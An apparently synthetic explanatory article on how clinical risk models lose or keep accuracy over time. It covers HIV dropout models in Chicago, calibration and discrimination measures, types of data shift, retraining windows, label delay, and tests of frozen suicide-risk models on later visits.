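# Do clinical risk models stay accurate over time? Frozen models compared with retraining on recent data

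## Patient-risk models and how their accuracy over time is measured

A patient-risk model, or clinical prediction model, is a formula or algorithm that uses a patient's recorded characteristics to estimate the probability of a particular event within a stated period. Developers build one from the records of past patients whose outcomes are known. Many are regression equations, such as the one in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024), which combines eight facts about a heart-attack patient into a probability of death within 30 days. Others use machine learning, for instance a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Training sets the numbers in the model, like the coefficients of the equation or the cut points of the trees, and a hospital then applies them to later patients.

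Those later patients may differ from the earlier ones because treatment improves, the mix of patients changes, or a new record system stores the same diagnosis under another code. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, note that health care still relies mostly on static models, which someone has to update from time to time. How urgently a model needs updating depends on how much accuracy it loses without updates, and "accuracy" covers several measures that can change independently.

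### Predicting who will leave HIV care in Chicago

People with HIV who take antiretroviral drugs every day can suppress the virus to a level at which they do not pass it on. That requires medical care for life, and many patients drop out. In *A Machine Learning System for Retaining Patients in HIV Care*, Kumar, Sung and colleagues (2020) describe two models they built, one for the University of Chicago's HIV clinic and one for Chicago's Department of Public Health, intended to identify people before they left care. Previously, the clinic phoned patients it had not seen for 12 months, and the department gave its outreach workers a monthly list of people who had been out of care for about 18 months.

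| | Clinic model | City model |
|---|---|---|
| When it scores a patient | At each appointment | Once a month |
| Event it predicts | No HIV visit in the next 6 months | No HIV care in the next 12 months |
| Who gets help | Top 10% of scores, about 150 appointments a year | Top 1% of scores, about 100–150 people a month |
| Share of that group who had the event | 30% | 65% |
| Same, for a simpler method | 18% (rules from clinic experts) | 43% (ranking by amount of virus in the blood) |
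| Share among all patients | 11% | 28% |

The clinic model used about 800 predictors, from laboratory results to the crime rate along the patient's route to the clinic, but the patient's record of past visits mattered most. In the last month the researchers tested for the city, 92 of the 161 people the model ranked as highest risk went on to miss a year of care, compared with about 45 expected if 161 people had been picked at random.

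The clinic figures are less certain because Ramachandran, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Predictive Analytics for Retention in Care in an Urban HIV Clinic*, had only 713 patients and 11,445 visits. They put the share at 35% instead of 30%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between test years. Chance variation this large makes a real decline hard to detect.

All these results come from past records. Ramachandran and colleagues left building the model into the clinic's record system for future work. Four years later, Kromash, Friedman and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Exploring the Feasibility of an Electronic Tool for Predicting Retention* that no such tool based on health records was in clinical use. Nigeria did put a comparable model into its national record system, according to the systematic review *Machine Learning in HIV Care and Antiretroviral Therapy* (2026).

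### Turning a score into an action

In the Chicago design, the department can look for 100 to 150 people a month, so it would rank everyone by score and start at the top. Whether the last person on the list has a risk of 40% or 60% does not affect who gets a visit.

Other programmes base decisions on the size of the risk. ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, helps surgeons choose between conservative and advanced surgery, often with a 10% threshold. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that this threshold implies doctors will accept up to nine needless advanced operations for each one that a cancer patient needs. The trade-off holds only if about one in ten patients given a 10% risk has cancer.

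A hospital can also add up its patients' predicted risks to forecast how many events to expect or to judge its own performance. Vanderbilt University Medical Center uses LACE+, a model of 30-day readmission, to judge its performance.

Some programmes fall between these types. When Kromash and colleagues surveyed 32 HIV care staff in Chicago, 25 wanted the tool to label patients as high, medium or low risk, and only five wanted a percentage. Twenty-one liked the idea of care coordinators phoning high-risk patients in the week before an appointment. These labels work by rank if "high" means the top tenth of patients, but if it means a risk above 30%, they are thresholds and the underlying percentages have to be accurate even though nobody sees them.

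### The measures, on forty invented patients

Suppose a clinic scores forty patients, and the model gives each of them one of four risks.

| Group (10 patients each) | Risk according to the model | Patients who dropped out | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 8 | 80% |
| B | 60% | 4 | 40% |
| C | 36% | 2 | 20% |
| D | 20% | 1 | 10% |
| All 40 | 20.6 dropouts expected | 15 | 37.5% |

Every risk is too high, yet the groups stand in exactly the right order.

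**Discrimination** is the ability to rank patients by risk. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve; many papers write AUC or c statistic). It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counted as half. Here 15 dropouts and 25 stayers make 375 pairs. The dropout has the higher score in 270 pairs and the lower score in 40, and the other 65 are ties. That gives an AUROC of 0.81, and no other ordering of the four groups would do better. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. A value of 1 would require every dropout to score higher than every stayer. Even a perfect set of risks will rarely achieve this, because a patient with a true risk of 10% sometimes drops out.

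The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the model's AUROC unchanged, although anyone following the model would then advise against advanced surgery for women who almost certainly have cancer.

**Calibration** is the agreement between predicted and observed frequencies. The simplest check is the observed-to-expected ratio (O:E), which is 15 / 20.6 = 0.73 in the table. A value below 1 means that the risks are too high on average. Two further measures come from fitting a small logistic regression to the model's own output:

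log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds according to the model

To find the *calibration intercept*, the analyst fixes b at 1 and estimates a. The ideal is 0, and a negative value means the model overestimates risk. In the table a is −0.81, so the real odds are four-ninths of the odds the model gives (in group A, 4 to 1 instead of 9 to 1). To find the *calibration slope*, the analyst estimates b as well. The ideal is 1, which is the value in the table. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low.

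None of these numbers is enough alone. In the heart-attack example of Riley and colleagues, the model predicted the total number of deaths almost exactly (O:E 1.01), but its slope was 0.72 because it overestimated risks above about 20%. Their second example, a model of breast-cancer recurrence, had an acceptable slope of 1.10, but there were 27% more recurrences than it predicted. They therefore ask for a calibration plot, a curve of observed frequency against predicted risk, alongside the numbers. Some studies summarize the plot as an *expected calibration error*, the average gap between predicted and observed frequency across groups of patients, weighted by group size. In the table it is 14 percentage points.

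The **Brier score** is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for an event, 0 for no event). A lower score is better. The score for the forty patients is 0.184, and it would be 0.163 with the correct risks of 80, 40, 20 and 10%. The score depends on both ranking and calibration, so it is useful for comparing models on the same patients.

Comparing Brier scores across years can mislead, because the score depends on how common the event is. A model that gives every patient the average risk scores 0.25 when half the patients have the event and about 0.01 when one in a hundred does. A falling Brier score may therefore mean only that the event has become rarer. The scaled Brier score corrects for this by measuring the improvement over that model, where 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfect prediction. The AUROC has a similar problem, since it also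 depends on the mix of patients.

### Which programme needs which measure

A clinic with time for ten calls phones group A and reaches eight of the fifteen dropouts. It would make the same ten calls with correct risks, so the overestimation does no harm here. If the clinic instead phones everyone with a predicted risk of 30% or more, it calls the thirty people in groups A, B and C. With correct risks it would call only twenty, and the ten extra calls reach two dropouts. A manager who plans staffing from the sum of the predicted risks prepares for 21 dropouts, but only 15 occur.

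*Net benefit*, which Van Calster and colleagues recommend for threshold decisions, takes the wasted calls into account. It is the proportion of patients rightly flagged minus the proportion wrongly flagged, with the second multiplied by the odds of the threshold (here 0.3 / 0.7). The model's net benefit is (14 − 16 × 3/7) / 40 = 0.18. Correct risks would give 0.21, and phoning all forty patients would give 0.11. Miscalibration has reduced the model's value, but the clinic is still better off with the model than without it.

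When a clinic can act on only a fixed number of patients, the natural measure is the *positive predictive value*, or precision: the share of flagged patients who go on to have the event. Vanderbilt's team judges its suicide-risk model by the inverse, the *number needed to screen*. Ramachandran and colleagues chose precision in the top 10% over the AUROC because the AUROC averages over every possible cut-off and their clinic would use only one. Van Calster and colleagues defend the AUROC as a measure of ranking, though they agree that no AUROC value proves a model useful. They warn against measures such as precision because a model with wrong probabilities can score best on them. This objection doesn't apply when the number of calls is fixed. Each additional patient on the list who would drop out of care then replaces one who would have stayed, so precision and net benefit rank competing models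 in the same order.

Fixed capacity protects a programme only from errors that don't change how the model ranks patients. If the model had wrongly given group C alone a 65% risk of dropping out, those patients would have moved ahead of group B, and a clinic with twenty calls would have reached ten dropouts instead of twelve.

### Testing on later patients

Developers commonly test a model on a random share of their data that they set aside. Mason, Friedman and colleagues (2023) did this in *Predictive Modeling of Lapses in Care for People Living with HIV*, using Chicago data on 191,492 HIV visits by 16,930 people between 2011 and 2019. They pooled the years, trained on a random 70% of the visits and tested on the other 30%. Their best model reached an AUROC of 0.776, compared with 0.674 for a baseline that used only demographics and the patient's history of lapses.

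The result is good evidence that the extra predictors help, but it doesn't show whether the model stays accurate over time, because every year supplied both training and test visits. Suppose that in 2018 the clinics began to see stable patients every nine months instead of every three. A long gap between visits, once a warning sign, would become routine, and a model trained on data up to 2017 would raise false alarms. The random split hides this because 70% of the visits from 2018 onwards are in the training data, so the model learns the new pattern before it is tested.

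*Temporal validation* removes the problem by training the model on patients from before a chosen date and testing it on later ones. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models* (2026), a study of live births after fertility treatment, includes both tests on the same 7,773 treatment cycles, once with a random split and once with training on 2019–2022 and testing on January 2023 to June 2024. A gap between two such results gives a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost over time.

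Methodologists disagree about how much temporal validation proves. *Deep learning to predict emergency department revisit using static and dynamic features* (2025) places it between internal validation, on patients from the same source, and external validation, on patients from elsewhere. The systematic review *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (2022) classes it as a weak form of validation. Both views make sense for a model meant for use in other hospitals, but temporal validation is the direct test of whether a model will still work next year in the hospital that built it.

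A single later period can be unusual, so some researchers repeat the test. In *temporal cross-validation*, the developer trains on everything before a certain date, tests on the next period, then moves the date forward and repeats the process. Kumar and colleagues moved it by a month for the city model and by a year for the clinic. They then picked the model that had most often come within five percentage points of the best precision over the last five periods. At the clinic they chose the random forest because its precision varied less from year to year, although its average was only slightly higher, at 30% against 29% for logistic regression. In *Applying Machine Learning to Predict Loss to Follow-Up*, Wu, Shaw and colleagues (2026) assessed models for 115,822 HIV patients in Haiti over four separate quarters and checked calibration as well as ranking.

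The dates need to account for *label delay*, the time it takes for an outcome to become known. On 1 January 2018, a clinic cannot know whether a patient seen the previous June will stay away for a year, so a model trained that day to predict a year's absence can learn only from patients seen by the start of 2017. Any real programme has this delay, and a test that ignores it lets the model learn from outcomes that nobody could have known at the time.

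### Four ways to maintain a model

Once a model is in use, its owners can leave it unchanged or update it in several ways. The example in the table is a model first trained on patients from 2014–2016 and intended for use throughout 2020. The outcome takes a year to observe, so 2018 is the last full year of patients whose outcomes are known at the start of 2020.

| Option | What the owners estimate anew | Years behind the 2020 predictions |
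|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | 2014–2016 |
| Recalibrated | One or two numbers that adjust the output | 2014–2016, adjusted on 2018 |
| Retrained, sliding window of three years | All parameters | 2016–2018 |
| Retrained, expanding window | All parameters | 2014–2018 |

A *frozen* model has fixed parameters but still receives current data about each patient. The Chicago clinic model recalculates a patient's risk at every appointment from the latest visits and test results, so the score could still rise or fall if the model were frozen.

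*Recalibration* uses the same regression that measures calibration. The model's owners estimate a, and sometimes b, on recent patients and apply the formula to every prediction. With a at −0.81 and b at 1, the invented risks of 90, 60, 36 and 20% become 80, 40, 20 and 10%. Because everyone gets the same correction, the order of the patients and the AUROC stay the same. Recalibration could therefore help the clinic that phones everyone above 30%, but not one whose list of the ten highest-risk patients has become inaccurate.

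*Retraining* estimates all the parameters again and can change how the model ranks patients. A *sliding window* drops old years, which helps if they have become misleading. Otherwise it hurts, because the model has fewer patients to learn from. The Chicago clinic had roughly 1,500 visits a year, and patients failed to stay in care after 8–12% of them, so a model with 800 predictors would have 120 to 180 such events to learn from in a one-year window. An *expanding window* keeps all the data, so old years can outnumber recent ones.

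Kumar and colleagues used an expanding window throughout, so the stability they report is that of a system refit every month or year. Refitting did change the clinic model. The early forests relied on demographic facts, while the later ones relied on the visit history that had accumulated by then. The researchers did not test a frozen forest. The closest they came to a frozen model was a fixed set of expert rules based on age, time on treatment, substance use and viral suppression. The precision of these rules varied widely and declined over the years, which the researchers attribute to a shift in the data. Each year's figure rests on at most about 150 flagged appointments, so the decline is only weak evidence of decay.

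## Theory: why a frozen model stays accurate or declines

Let x stand for everything the record contains about a patient at the time of a prediction, and y for the outcome: 1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't. The joint distribution, meaning how often each combination of x and y occurs, splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) is the distribution of patient characteristics x. A risk model estimates P(y | x), the probability of the event for a patient with characteristics x. A frozen model keeps the estimate from its training years, so it becomes inaccurate when P(y | x) changes.

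Van Amsterdam (2024) explains in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that the two main measures of accuracy react to different changes. Calibration depends on P(y | x), the probability of the event given a patient's characteristics. The AUROC depends on P(x | y), the distribution of characteristics among patients who had the event and among those who didn't.

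### Four kinds of change

This example uses the forty invented patients from the previous section, ten in each group. Before any change, the clinic's frozen model gives the groups their correct risks of 80, 40, 20 and 10%. Each row of the table changes one thing about this clinic, and the refitted model uses unlimited data from after the change.

| Change | True risks, groups A to D | AUROC, frozen | AUROC, refitted | O:E, frozen |
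|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80, 40, 20, 10% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Covariate shift: 20 patients in B, 20 in C, none in A or D | 40% in B, 20% in C | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Lower outcome rate: everyone's odds halve | 67, 25, 11, 5% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Concept drift: a new treatment works in group A only | 20, 40, 20, 10% | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Recording change: A loses the diagnosis code that distinguished it from C | 80, 40, 20, 10% | 0.62 | 0.67 | 1.67 |

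**Covariate shift** changes P(x) but not P(y | x). *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on elderly patients and then used for younger ones. In the table, the clinic no longer sees its highest-risk and lowest-risk patients. Every predicted risk is still correct, but the AUROC falls from 0.81 to 0.62 because patients with similar risks are hard to rank. Refitting doesn't help, since it would produce the same model.

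*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a test of 104 cardiovascular models on patients from clinical trials. The median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and about a third of the fall occurred because the trial patients were more alike. Conversely, if a hospital's patients become more varied, the AUROC rises even if the model is unchanged.

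A model stays calibrated after a covariate shift only if it was already right for every kind of patient. Suppose risk rises slowly until age 70 and steeply afterwards, and developers fit a straight line to patients who are mostly in their fifties and sixties. The line fits well on average until the hospital starts to admit many people in their eighties. A characteristic missing from the record causes the same problem. If more patients are homeless and the record has no field for housing, the shift in P(x) looks like a change in P(y | x), because patients with identical records now have a higher risk.

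**A change in the outcome rate** makes the event more or less common for everyone. Guan and colleagues describe a sepsis model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, which is then used at a hospital where 20% do. If septic patients look the same at both hospitals, and so do patients without sepsis, then P(x | y) and the AUROC stay the same. The odds of sepsis are 1 to 9 at the first hospital and 1 to 4 at the second, so every patient's odds are 2.25 times what the model predicts. A patient with a predicted risk of 30% has an actual risk of 49%.

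The same arithmetic applies to one hospital whose rate changes over time, and recalibrating the intercept fully corrects the error. Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, simulate a slightly different version in which P(x) stays fixed and only the model's intercept changes, as in the third row of the table. The AUROC then changes only slightly (from 0.807 to 0.814 in the forty patients).

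Van Amsterdam argues that a new mix of patients is a covariate shift if the patients' characteristics cause the outcome, and a change in the outcome rate if the outcome causes the characteristics. In prognosis, characteristics such as age and cholesterol help to cause the later event, so a new mix changes P(x), which affects the AUROC but not calibration. In diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms, so a new mix changes P(y), which affects calibration but not the AUROC. Van Amsterdam tested this by comparing the original and later AUROCs of 342 cardiovascular models in 1,170 validation studies. The AUROC varied more for prognostic models, as the theory predicts, but only 16 of the studies concerned diagnostic models, so the evidence is weak. Models of readmission, dropout or suicide are prognostic, so a moderate fall in their AUROC with good calibration may reflect only a new mix of patients.

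**Concept drift** changes P(y | x) by different amounts for different patients. New treatments and guidelines cause it, as does treatment prompted by the model itself. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) gives an example from an insurer's members in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. In 2019, the share of members who had an inpatient consultation within three months fell from 0.52% to 0.35%. If everyone's odds had fallen by the same factor, the rate among people with congestive heart failure would have dropped from 7.5% to about 5%, but it dropped to 1.8%. A model from the year before therefore overestimated these patients' risk and ranked them too high. Updating only the intercept can't correct this, and it performed poorly in the simulations of Elayan and colleagues whenever the links between predictors and outcome had changed.

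**A change in recording** alters what the data mean while the patients stay the same. Laboratories estimate kidney function with a formula, and between 2017 and 2018 many of those in the insurer's data switched to a newer formula with its own code. Ji and colleagues had trained each model to predict a low result under one code. The 2017 model for the old code correctly identified people with poor kidney function, but their low results now appeared under the new code, so the predictions counted as errors. The 2017 model for the new code was trained on data from the few laboratories that had switched early, and it missed many cases. Once the researchers merged the six kidney-function codes into one outcome, the 2017 and 2018 models both reached an AUROC of about 0.91 on the 2018 patients.

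In the last row of the table, refitting on the new records raises the AUROC only from 0.62 to 0.67, because the data no longer separate group A from group C. Linking the new code to the old one would restore the AUROC to 0.81 without retraining. Davis and colleagues likewise distinguish technical faults of this kind, which a hospital can correct at the source, from shifts that require an updated model.

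Recording can also change gradually. In a registry of Polish intensive care units, the share of patients with recorded high blood pressure rose from 37.5% to 61.1% between 2010 and 2020 (Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues, 2026, *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*). At first these patients were less likely to die than the others (odds ratio 0.85), but later they were slightly more likely to. The researchers doubt that the disease itself changed. They think the diagnosis once marked a select group of well-managed patients and lost this meaning when most patients had it.

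Real events mix the four kinds of shift. In 2020, the insurer's members made fewer routine visits, which looks like a covariate shift. Diabetes claims also fell, but prescriptions for the diabetes drug metformin rose, so the fall in claims came from a change in recording rather than a drop in the disease.

A covariate shift can lower the AUROC of a model that is still the best available, so a falling AUROC is weak evidence that a model needs replacing. Ji and colleagues therefore tested last year's model and one trained on this year's patients, both on this year's patients. The new model was better in 98 of 1,010 tasks (9.7%), and 62 of the 98 were in 2020. A simpler check, whether last year's model had a lower AUROC this year than last, flagged 72 tasks. The new model was no better in 35 of those, and it was better in 61 tasks that the check missed. The 9.7% is weak evidence about models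 frozen for longer, because the two models were only a year apart. It also excludes tasks where only calibration got worse, because the researchers judged the models by AUROC.

### Why ranking often outlasts calibration

EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, is a typical case. Van Calster and colleagues summarize its record on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. Observed mortality fell from 4.1% in 2001 to 2.8% in 2011, while average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. By 2011, the model predicted nearly three times as many deaths as occurred. Its AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline.

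A frozen model can keep ranking patients well while its calibration worsens, because many changes in medicine affect most patients in the same direction. Better anaesthesia and postoperative care, for example, lower the risk of both frail and fit patients. If everyone's log-odds fall by about the same amount, the patients keep their order and the AUROC barely changes, but the model becomes miscalibrated and overestimates their risk.

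Another reason a frozen model can stay accurate is that a few strong predictors, whose effects change little, often account for most of the differences in predicted risk. In the Polish registry, each year of age multiplied the odds of death by about 1.02 in every period, which gives a 75-year-old about 1.8 times the odds of a 45-year-old. Earlier admissions also remain predictive, because the chronic illnesses behind them usually persist. The effects of weak predictors can then change a lot without much changing how the model ranks patients. Suppose a score adds up two independent predictors, measured on the same scale, with weights of 1 and 0.3. If the second predictor stops affecting risk, the frozen score still has a correlation of 0.96 with the correct one, compared with 0.29 if the first stops affecting risk instead.

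Shifts in patients' risks can also offset each other. Van Amsterdam constructs a population with two clusters of patients, one with risks around 25% and the other around 75%. Moving the low cluster towards zero raises the AUROC, moving the high cluster towards 50% lowers it, and the right combination leaves it unchanged. This weakens van Amsterdam's claim that if calibration and AUROC both stay the same, the two populations can't have differed in any way that matters. The differences may have offset each other, and later shifts may not.

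Liberski and colleagues examined 48 characteristics across 25,344 admissions in the Polish registry and found that the link with death had changed for 22 of them. The odds ratio for circulatory failure on admission, for example, rose from 2.99 to 4.80, while the one for cancer fell from 0.96 to 0.46. Much of this came from changes in which units reported and which patients they admitted, and only six links still changed significantly after the researchers adjusted for both.

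They then divided the admissions by date into five equal blocks. Four times, they fitted a model to the earlier blocks and tested it on the next one. The AUROCs on the test blocks were 0.759, 0.752, 0.781 and 0.795. A model fitted to all five blocks scored only 0.004 to 0.008 higher on the same patients, even though its training data included them. The calibration slopes stayed fairly close to 1, ranging from 0.99 to 1.19. In the last block, however, the model predicted a mortality of 44.4%, but 40.5% of the patients died, and the calibration intercept was −0.204. Most of the model's loss of accuracy was in the overall level of risk. The test was mild because the researchers refitted the model before each new block, so it never had to predict more than one block ahead.

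Ranking does fail when a strong predictor changes its meaning, as in the table's last two rows, or when a change affects the group of patients the programme serves. An AUROC for the whole population can hide a failure in one group. In 93% of their tasks, Ji and colleagues found some group for which last year's model was worse, though this figure is inflated because the algorithm searched for such groups and could use the outcome to define them.

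### How much recent data to use

A short training window keeps the data recent, as is usually advised, but includes fewer patients. A small calculation shows how these two effects balance.

Suppose one coefficient, such as the log-odds that a previous admission adds, moves by d every period in the same direction. An estimate from one period's patients is right on average for that period, with a sampling variance of s. Averaging the estimates from w periods reduces the variance to s/w.

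The average describes the middle of the window, however, and the model has to predict the next period. Say that the window ended L periods ago, where L = 0 means that it includes the period that has just finished. Its middle lies (w − 1)/2 periods before its end, its end lies L periods before the latest period, and the next period is one further on. The distance is L + 1 + (w − 1)/2, or L + (w + 1)/2 periods, and the coefficient has moved by d in each of them. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of this movement:

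error = s/w + d² × (L + (w + 1)/2)²

With s = 0.04 and d = 0.1 the results are as follows.

| Training data | Error from chance | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest period | 0.0400 | 0.0100 | 0.0500 |
| Latest two periods | 0.0200 | 0.0225 | 0.0425 |
| Latest three periods | 0.0133 | 0.0400 | 0.0533 |
| Two periods, model then frozen for three more | 0.0200 | 0.2025 | 0.2225 |

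A model trained on two periods of data has the lowest error. If the hospital then leaves that model unchanged for three more periods, its error becomes five times as large, and nearly all of that error comes from drift.

With a drift ten times slower (d = 0.01), the best training window is about nine periods and gives an error of 0.0069. Freezing this model for three more periods raises the error only to 0.0108. A model refitted on the latest period alone has an error of 0.0401, and the frozen nine-period model stays below that for 13 periods. Whether retraining beats freezing depends on the speed of the drift and on how many patients the new model is fitted to.

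For L = 0, the formula is lowest where w² × (w + 1) = 2s/d². For long windows, the best w is therefore roughly the cube root of 2s/d², so it is roughly proportional to d^(−2/3). More patients per period make s smaller and the best window shorter. The best window for a hospital with eight times as many patients as a small clinic is about half as many periods long.

More general theory leads to the same rule. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) considers a model trained on the latest r observations. Its statistical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√r, while its drift error grows in proportion to r. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Brock and Nagler, 2026) analyses a regression with p coefficients that gives older data less weight. Its bound on the error has the same two parts as the formula above, a variance and a squared drift. Under steady drift,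 the best window grows with the cube root of p, so it is about twice as long for a model with eight times as many predictors.

Brock and Nagler also define drift more narrowly than earlier theory did, as movement in the best coefficients rather than in the whole distribution of the data. In a linear regression with the right predictors in the right form, the best coefficients stay the same when the mix of patients changes or the outcome becomes harder to predict. Old data then introduce no bias, so the analyst should use all of them. Under the earlier bounds, both changes count as drift, which would lead the analyst to discard useful years of data. When the coefficients do drift, but slowly, the earlier bounds still give training windows that are too short, because they depend on the size of the drift when they should depend on its square, which is much smaller.

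The worked example makes the strong assumptions that drift is steady and in one direction, that all periods in the window have equal weight, and that each period has the same number of patients. If the direction of each step is random, a frozen model becomes outdated more slowly, because the expected squared movement after four periods is 4d² instead of 16d². The formula also measures the error in only one coefficient. As the score with two predictors showed, a weak coefficient can be quite wrong before the ranking of patients changes.

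*Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) considers a sudden break after which nothing changes. If the analyst knows when a large break happened, the natural window is exactly the periods since then. That window can be wrong if the break is small. Suppose a model has learned from eight stable periods, again with s = 0.04, and the coefficient then jumps.

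| Squared error after the jump | Jump of 0.5 | Jump of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model (eight old periods) | 0.255 | 0.015 |
| Refitted on the one new period | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Refitted on all nine periods | 0.202 | 0.012 |

After the large jump, the old data make the model less accurate, and refitting on even one new period works better. After the small jump, refitting on the new period alone more than doubles the error, and using old and new data together works best. Similarly, in simulations by Elayan and colleagues, adding data from another time or place generally improved a model, even when those data differed somewhat from the target population.

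Nobody knows d, or the size of a jump, in advance. Han and colleagues therefore compare estimates from windows of different lengths. If a long window disagrees with a short one by more than chance would explain, their algorithm treats the difference as drift and chooses a shorter window. They prove that the result is as good as if the analyst had known the best window, up to a logarithmic factor. Their method estimates a model's current error instead of its coefficients, so the same trade-off applies to monitoring. A hospital's estimate from one month of patients is noisy, while a three-year average is stable but partly out of date.

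Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai (2026), in *When to Retrain After Drift*, ask how long to wait before retraining a model after a sudden change in the data. Retraining too early fits the model to noise, while retraining too late keeps the outdated model in use longer. Their test uses only the incoming data to estimate when there is enough to retrain, and it matched or beat the best fixed waiting time on data such as motion-capture recordings. It assumes that each observation largely determines the next, which is true of a moving body but not of unrelated patients arriving at a clinic.

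### Label delay

In the formula, L = 0 means that the analyst can train on the period that has just ended. Label delay makes this impossible for many clinical outcomes. With the one-year outcome of the previous section, a model trained at the start of 2020 can use patients only up to 2018, so L is 1. With s = 0.04 and d = 0.1, the best window shrinks to a single period and the lowest possible error rises from 0.0425 to 0.08. Even a hospital that retrains as often as it can lacks the "immediately preceding data" that would help most, because those patients' outcomes aren't known yet.

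The analyst also can't use only the recent patients whose outcome is already known. Six months after a visit, the hospital knows which patients have died or come back, but no one has yet completed a year without the event. A training set of known outcomes would therefore consist almost entirely of patients who had the event, and the model would overestimate risk.

The delay is as long as the prediction period, which for cancer survival can be ten years. Booth, Riley and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal recalibration for improving prognostic model development and risk predictions*, point out that a model of ten-year survival needs data on patients diagnosed at least ten years ago, and treatment may have improved since then. They tested two partial solutions using data from 48,861 Americans diagnosed with colon cancer between 1996 and 2005.

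Both remedies split the ten years of follow-up into short intervals. A patient diagnosed in 1996 who is still alive in 2004 provides data on the current risk of dying in the ninth year after diagnosis, though not on how well new patients do in their first. *Period analysis* uses only the follow-up within a recent window, here 2004–2005, so it estimates risk in the early years from new patients and in the later years from patients diagnosed earlier. This left 2,900 deaths from colon cancer to analyse instead of 12,040, which roughly doubled the standard errors of the coefficients. *Temporal recalibration* estimates the coefficients from all the patients and uses the recent window only for the baseline, the part of the model that sets the general level of risk.

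Booth and colleagues then predicted ten-year survival for 5,601 people diagnosed in 2006. The standard model predicted 17% more deaths from colon cancer than occurred, and the recalibrated model predicted 9% more. Period analysis did about as well as recalibration. All three models had a c-index of 0.788. The c-index measures ranking as the AUROC does, but for survival times. Part of the remaining error is probably unavoidable, because a window that ends in 2005 can't include later improvements.

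Temporal recalibration assumes that the coefficients haven't changed, so it corrects for a falling death rate but not for concept drift. The window must again be short enough to keep the data up to date but long enough to include enough deaths. In a follow-up paper, *Using temporal recalibration to improve the calibration of risk prediction models*, Booth, Mozumder and colleagues (2023) note that earlier period-analysis studies used windows of one to five years. They also extend the method to models that predict deaths from cancer and from other causes separately.

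Label delay makes a shift harder to detect as well as to correct. A hospital can see on the same day that its patients are older or that a code has disappeared from the records. But it needs outcomes to see that the outcome rate or P(y | x) has changed, and Ji and colleagues note that these may not arrive for some time. If the relationship between patient characteristics and a one-year outcome changed in April 2020, the hospital would have to wait until April 2021 to confirm that a patient seen in the month of the change had stayed free of the event. Until then, retraining on complete outcomes would have fitted the model to the old relationship again.

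## Observation: frozen models tested on later years

Tests of frozen models on patients from later years give the most direct evidence of how fast patients, treatment and records change.

### Suicide risk after mental health visits

Researchers at several American health systems that pool their records for mental health research used visits between 2009 and mid-2015 to build a model that estimates a patient's probability of self-harm, fatal or not, within 90 days of a visit. The health systems later introduced suicide prevention programmes, which might have made the model outdated. Simon, Cruz and colleagues (2023) applied it unchanged to about 13.1 million visits to mental health specialists between late 2015 and 2019. The AUROC ranged from 0.840 to 0.849, compared with 0.851 in the original test, and calibration was also similar.

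Simon and colleagues also built a new model for each year from 2015 to 2019, since a frozen model can perform consistently over time and still be worse than a new one. Each new model was trained on a random 65% of that year's visits, with 311 possible predictors, and tested on the other 35%. The new models had AUROCs of 0.790 to 0.853. The frozen model's AUROC never fell below 0.840, so refitting raised the AUROC by at most 0.013 in any year.

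Simon and colleagues gave the new models an advantage by testing each one on data from the year it was trained on. A hospital could not do this because it has to wait for outcomes before it can train on them, even when the outcome is measured at 90 days. The study also split the data by visit, so a patient with several visits in a year could appear in both the training and test sets. The new models still did no better, so the old one had probably lost very little accuracy. The new models relied on mostly the same predictors as the old one, but the later ones used a depression questionnaire more often because clinics had begun to record it more often.

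Walker, Shortreed and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Electronic Health Record-Based Suicide Risk Prediction Models on Contemporary Data*, had already tested models from the same research network on 10.8 million visits to seven health systems from 2014 to 2017. Some of these models predict suicide attempts and others suicide deaths. Each has separate versions for visits to mental health specialists and for general medical visits at which the doctor recorded a mental health or substance use diagnosis.

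| Event within 90 days | Type of visit | AUROC, original test | AUROC, later visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide attempt | Specialist | 0.851 | 0.862 |
| Suicide attempt | General medical | 0.853 | 0.864 |
| Suicide death | Specialist | 0.861 | 0.806 |
| Suicide death | General medical | 0.833 | 0.804 |

The models that predicted attempts did slightly better than before. The models that predicted deaths did worse. Their decline was clear for specialist visits but less certain for general medical visits, where the confidence intervals overlap. The later data contained 9,109 attempts but only 356 deaths.

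Walker and colleagues ruled out some causes. American hospitals switched to new diagnosis codes, ICD-10, in October 2015, but the attempt models use every diagnosis code that the death models use, and the attempt models had no such problem. The researchers had also changed some definitions in their database, but when they rebuilt the 2009–2015 data under the new definitions, the models' scores barely changed.

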